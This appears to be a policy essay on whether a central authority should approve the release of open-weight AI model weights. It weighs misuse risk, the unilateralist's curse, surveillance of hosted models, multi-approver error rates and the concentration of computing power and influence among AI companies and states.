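If nine developers keep a dangerous model private and a tenth publishes one, attackers will use the tenth. A rule that binds most developers may therefore achieve surprisingly little. Suppose 20 developers could each publish such a model, and each has a 20% chance of doing so within a year unless a rule stops it. Without a rule, the chance that at least one publishes is

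1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

A rule that binds half of the developers lowers the chance that any of them publishes only to 89%, and one that binds 18 lowers it to 36%. Most of the protection comes from binding the last few developers, who are likely to be the hardest to bind because they are abroad, unknown to the regulator or unwilling to cooperate. Under the unilateralist's curse, the developer that publishes also tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

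The authority must also act before anything has gone wrong. Courts and police mostly deal with harm that has happened, and they can examine evidence of it. An approver would stop a company that had hurt nobody, based on a prediction. Predictions leave more room for judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check.

Bostrom (2017) gave a more general version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected openness to increase the number of groups with AI close to the best available. A leader with a long head start can pause for six months to finish its safety work, but one with many close rivals would lose its lead by pausing. With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

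Bostrom also considered what happens if some technology favours attackers, for example if anyone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, while protection against it remained far too expensive. With many independent groups able to make it, one would eventually release it, through malice, blackmail or accident. He concluded that the world might then need an institution capable of robust global coordination. On this view, openness increases the need for such an institution but also makes coordination less likely, because more groups would have to agree.

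Bostrom wrote before today's language models existed, mainly about published source code and research, and his long-term concern was superintelligent AI. Published weights strengthen part of his argument, because the recipient gets the result of the training as well as the method. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also reports that the number of organisations releasing open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number releasing closed ones. Most of those open-weight models are probably harmless, so a count of publishers overstates how many publishers an approver would have to cover.

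Hosted access also needs rules that cover everyone, because an attacker can choose the closed model with the weakest safeguards. But a regulator can correct a careless host. If attackers misuse a hosted model 10 times a month and the regulator notices after three months, there will have been 30 incidents. At the same rate, published weights would allow 600 over five years, unless defences improved. A regulator of hosts can therefore learn from its mistakes while the harm is still tolerable.

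The argument also depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, publishing it does not undo other developers' restraint, and there is no reason to bind 20 developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accordingly closes only the most capable of its three tiers, leaving the others open to preserve benefits such as private use and independent auditing.

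### The argument that open weights need a weaker one

Once an authority approves the release of a model's weights, it can no longer see who uses the model, change its answers or cut anyone off. A host that runs the model as a service keeps all these powers for as long as people depend on that service.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, explains why this matters in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her prompts, a government can ask for them and a spy can steal them. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a bank they trust, which excludes many people living under authoritarian governments. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Access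 can disappear quickly even in a democracy, as when the June 2026 order cut off every user of two hosted models.

An approver doesn't have to own or run a model either. This partly answers Howard's objection to the licensing proposals of 2023, under which a developer would need permission even to build an advanced model. He feared that a licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. A body that only approves releases would have less power, because anyone could still train a model and use it privately without permission.

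Howard's other concern is harder to answer. People with the full weights can retrain a model, study its internal activity and use it to build a better one, while everyone else gets a narrow service that the owner controls. He expected ambitious people to try to steal the weights or get jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled them. A release authority could produce this situation without owning any models, because a refused model stays with its developer. If the authority refused only the best two of 40 models, two companies would have sole control of the most capable AI. Everyone else would have to use those models through a hosted service, so the dissident's prompts would again be stored on a company's server.

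The claim that approval doesn't require watching users therefore holds for models that pass, and only while training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so for now an approver can keep track of a few dozen companies and their data centres. Howard argued that people could eventually train large models by linking their home computers, because gaming chips can also train AI. He quoted the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who wrote that controlling training at that level would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered unacceptable. Home computers have not produced a frontier model, but falling costs make that more likely.

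Power would still be concentrated without an approver. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but worries that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. Anthropic chose which defenders got Mythos Preview, and MiniMax reserved M4's restricted abilities for Chinese institutions, though no law required either decision. Companies can also change their own rules more easily than a regulator can withdraw a law. 程 reported that the summary of DeepSeek's release policy was gone from the company's website a day after it appeared, although DeepSeek may still follow the policy and other people had saved copies.

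Amodei therefore rejects the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. In a post on X, he compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees the same proposals as "regulatory capture", an attempt to frighten the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The comparison with courts works only if the body approving models publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and faces appeals. If an agency could refuse a model by private letter, much of Sacks's suspicion would be justified.

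### If safeguards in the weights work, partly work or fail

If developers could train capable models without dangerous abilities, and attackers could not easily restore those abilities, a body that approves releases would rarely refuse one. It would still have to oversee every developer able to train a capable model, because one that skipped the safeguards could publish a dangerous model. But its job would be to check that the safeguards were in place, much like checking that new cars have working brakes. Developers would lose little by complying, and foreign governments would have less reason to resist a common rule.

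Present safeguards work only in part, and deciding whether they are good enough may require the most judgement. Filtering training data suppresses specialised facts about viruses more than it suppresses hacking skill, so an approver might accept a filtered model's biology results but still want to delay its release until software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. Somebody would also have to decide which attackers a country should be prepared to tolerate, because no test can settle that. If restoring a dangerous ability costs $200, the safeguard stops hardly anyone with the necessary skill, while at $200,000 it would stop many criminals but few governments.

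If safeguards fail completely, a government can block the release of every open model with a dangerous ability, and keep doing so as more developers become able to build them. Or it can allow these models and use its authority to require defences elsewhere, for example by making every DNA supplier screen orders and every hospital meet security standards. This leaves people free to use models as they like, but it depends on the defences working. There is no defence against Bostrom's microorganism, so only blocking release would help, and only if the block covered every developer.

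### Ways to limit an approver's power

A narrow threshold would limit the number of developers an approver has to deal with, at least at first. Amodei favours testing that is stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, which he says puts the leading companies at a disadvantage and helps their challengers. However, keeping the threshold narrow would probably mean changing the level of danger at which it applies.

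If the cost of reaching a given ability halves every six and a half months, as Pilz and colleagues' figures imply, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $60 million in 26 months. Perhaps 5 developers can afford $1 billion and 100 can afford $60 million. An approver that kept the same danger threshold would then have authority over 20 times as many developers. An approver that tested only frontier models could keep supervising about 5, but it would let through models as capable as ones it had once considered dangerous. Better defences could resolve this by making the older ability safe enough to release.

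An authority could also have the power to delay a release but not forbid it. Developers might have to wait six months between completing any model above the threshold and publishing its weights. They would register a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. Officials would need to see very little, and they could not favour one company by giving it a faster answer. A developer that used the wait to add safeguards would have to show that the new file came from the registered one, which is technically difficult.

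A fixed delay gives defenders time to patch software, but it also delays harmless models above the threshold. Six months would be far too short for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, so a government that wanted to guard against such models would still need the power to block their release.

Several approvers could also share the decision. Suppose each has a 5% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of refusing a harmless one, and their mistakes are independent.

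| Rule for publication | Dangerous model gets through | Harmless model stays private |
|---|---|---|
| A single approver decides | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring approval from two out of three bodies reduces both kinds of mistake and prevents any one of them from blocking or approving a model alone. The three could be of different kinds, such as a government agency, a group of universities and an industry organisation. Amodei supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The improvement would be smaller if all three relied on the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same dangers.

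If the United States, the European Union and China each decided separately whether to approve a model's release, a developer would need only one approval to publish, and people everywhere could download the file. The second row of the table would then apply, with nearly three times the risk of a single approver. For the third row to apply, governments would have to agree not to let their developers publish without a second country's consent. Dividing authority among approvers therefore takes more international coordination than giving it to one.

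### Do open weights disperse power?

The case against a central gatekeeper depends on the assumption that publishing weights spreads power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists several ways it can, including by increasing competition and giving more people influence over how AI develops, though it adds that these benefits do not settle whether to release any particular model. The market is currently concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, says that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs.

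A model's weights are of limited use without the hardware to run them. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory would take 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Smaller models need much less memory but are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the top model on an index of general ability, and the best on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, making it the most common one. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need, so his dissident might have to rent a server or use somebody else's.

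Moonshot has too little hardware to meet demand for K3 on its own. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new K3 subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computers. In the article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing the weights let Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies had paid for. As a result, much of the power over K3's users passed to cloud companies.

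This is still a real change, because users can switch from one host to another. A government that wanted to cut someone off from the model would have to get every host in every country to refuse them, along with anyone else who has a rack of servers.

Amodei thinks open weights help with the concentration of power but shift much of it to whoever has the most computing power, which he says is roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps the hardware makers. Bostrom predicted a similar shift from open research and saw some merit in it. In 2017 he described computing power as fairly widely distributed, so he expected influence over AI to follow existing wealth and political power instead of going to one group that happened to make a breakthrough. Recent trends fit Amodei's account better. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into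 ever larger data centres, and raises the concern that concentrated power could be the default.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, would benefit from open models in any case, because it gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips (Artzi, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). More than 200,000 companies use the site, and SiliconANGLE describes it as the practical route to an open-weight model for most enterprises. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to everyone and not require Nvidia's chips. Anyone may copy the files elsewhere, but if most people look for models in one place, its owner can influence which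 ones they find.

Publishers can also keep influence over users. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that a weight file gives a country control over only one layer of what it needs, and that Chinese companies are building dependence through the other layers.

- **Chips.** In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. It retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. When DeepSeek released a new model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.
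- **Cloud services.** Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud.
- **Skills.** Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar programmes, but each company's trainees learn its own tools.

Sharma compares this to the spread of Chinese telecoms equipment. Ethiopia accepted a $1.5 billion offer from the Chinese company ZTE in 2006 because it came without demands to liberalise the economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

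Sharma recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because a country can keep a weight file forever and copy it at will. Moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia build on both Chinese and American models so that they don't depend on either country. A ministry that can switch to another model within a few months is not very dependent, but it would become more dependent if its software and its engineers' experience were all tied to one family of models.

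*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that open weights create a real commons only when people also share control of the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind them. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies. Either would require public money or cooperation on a large scale, and therefore some central organisation, but its role would be to build models rather than forbid them.

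Without such an alternative, users still depend on the publisher for the next model, since few can afford to train one. Sharma reports that the Chinese government has considered export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. If it imposed them, a hospital in Kenya could keep using the Chinese model it had already downloaded, but would need another supplier when that model became outdated.
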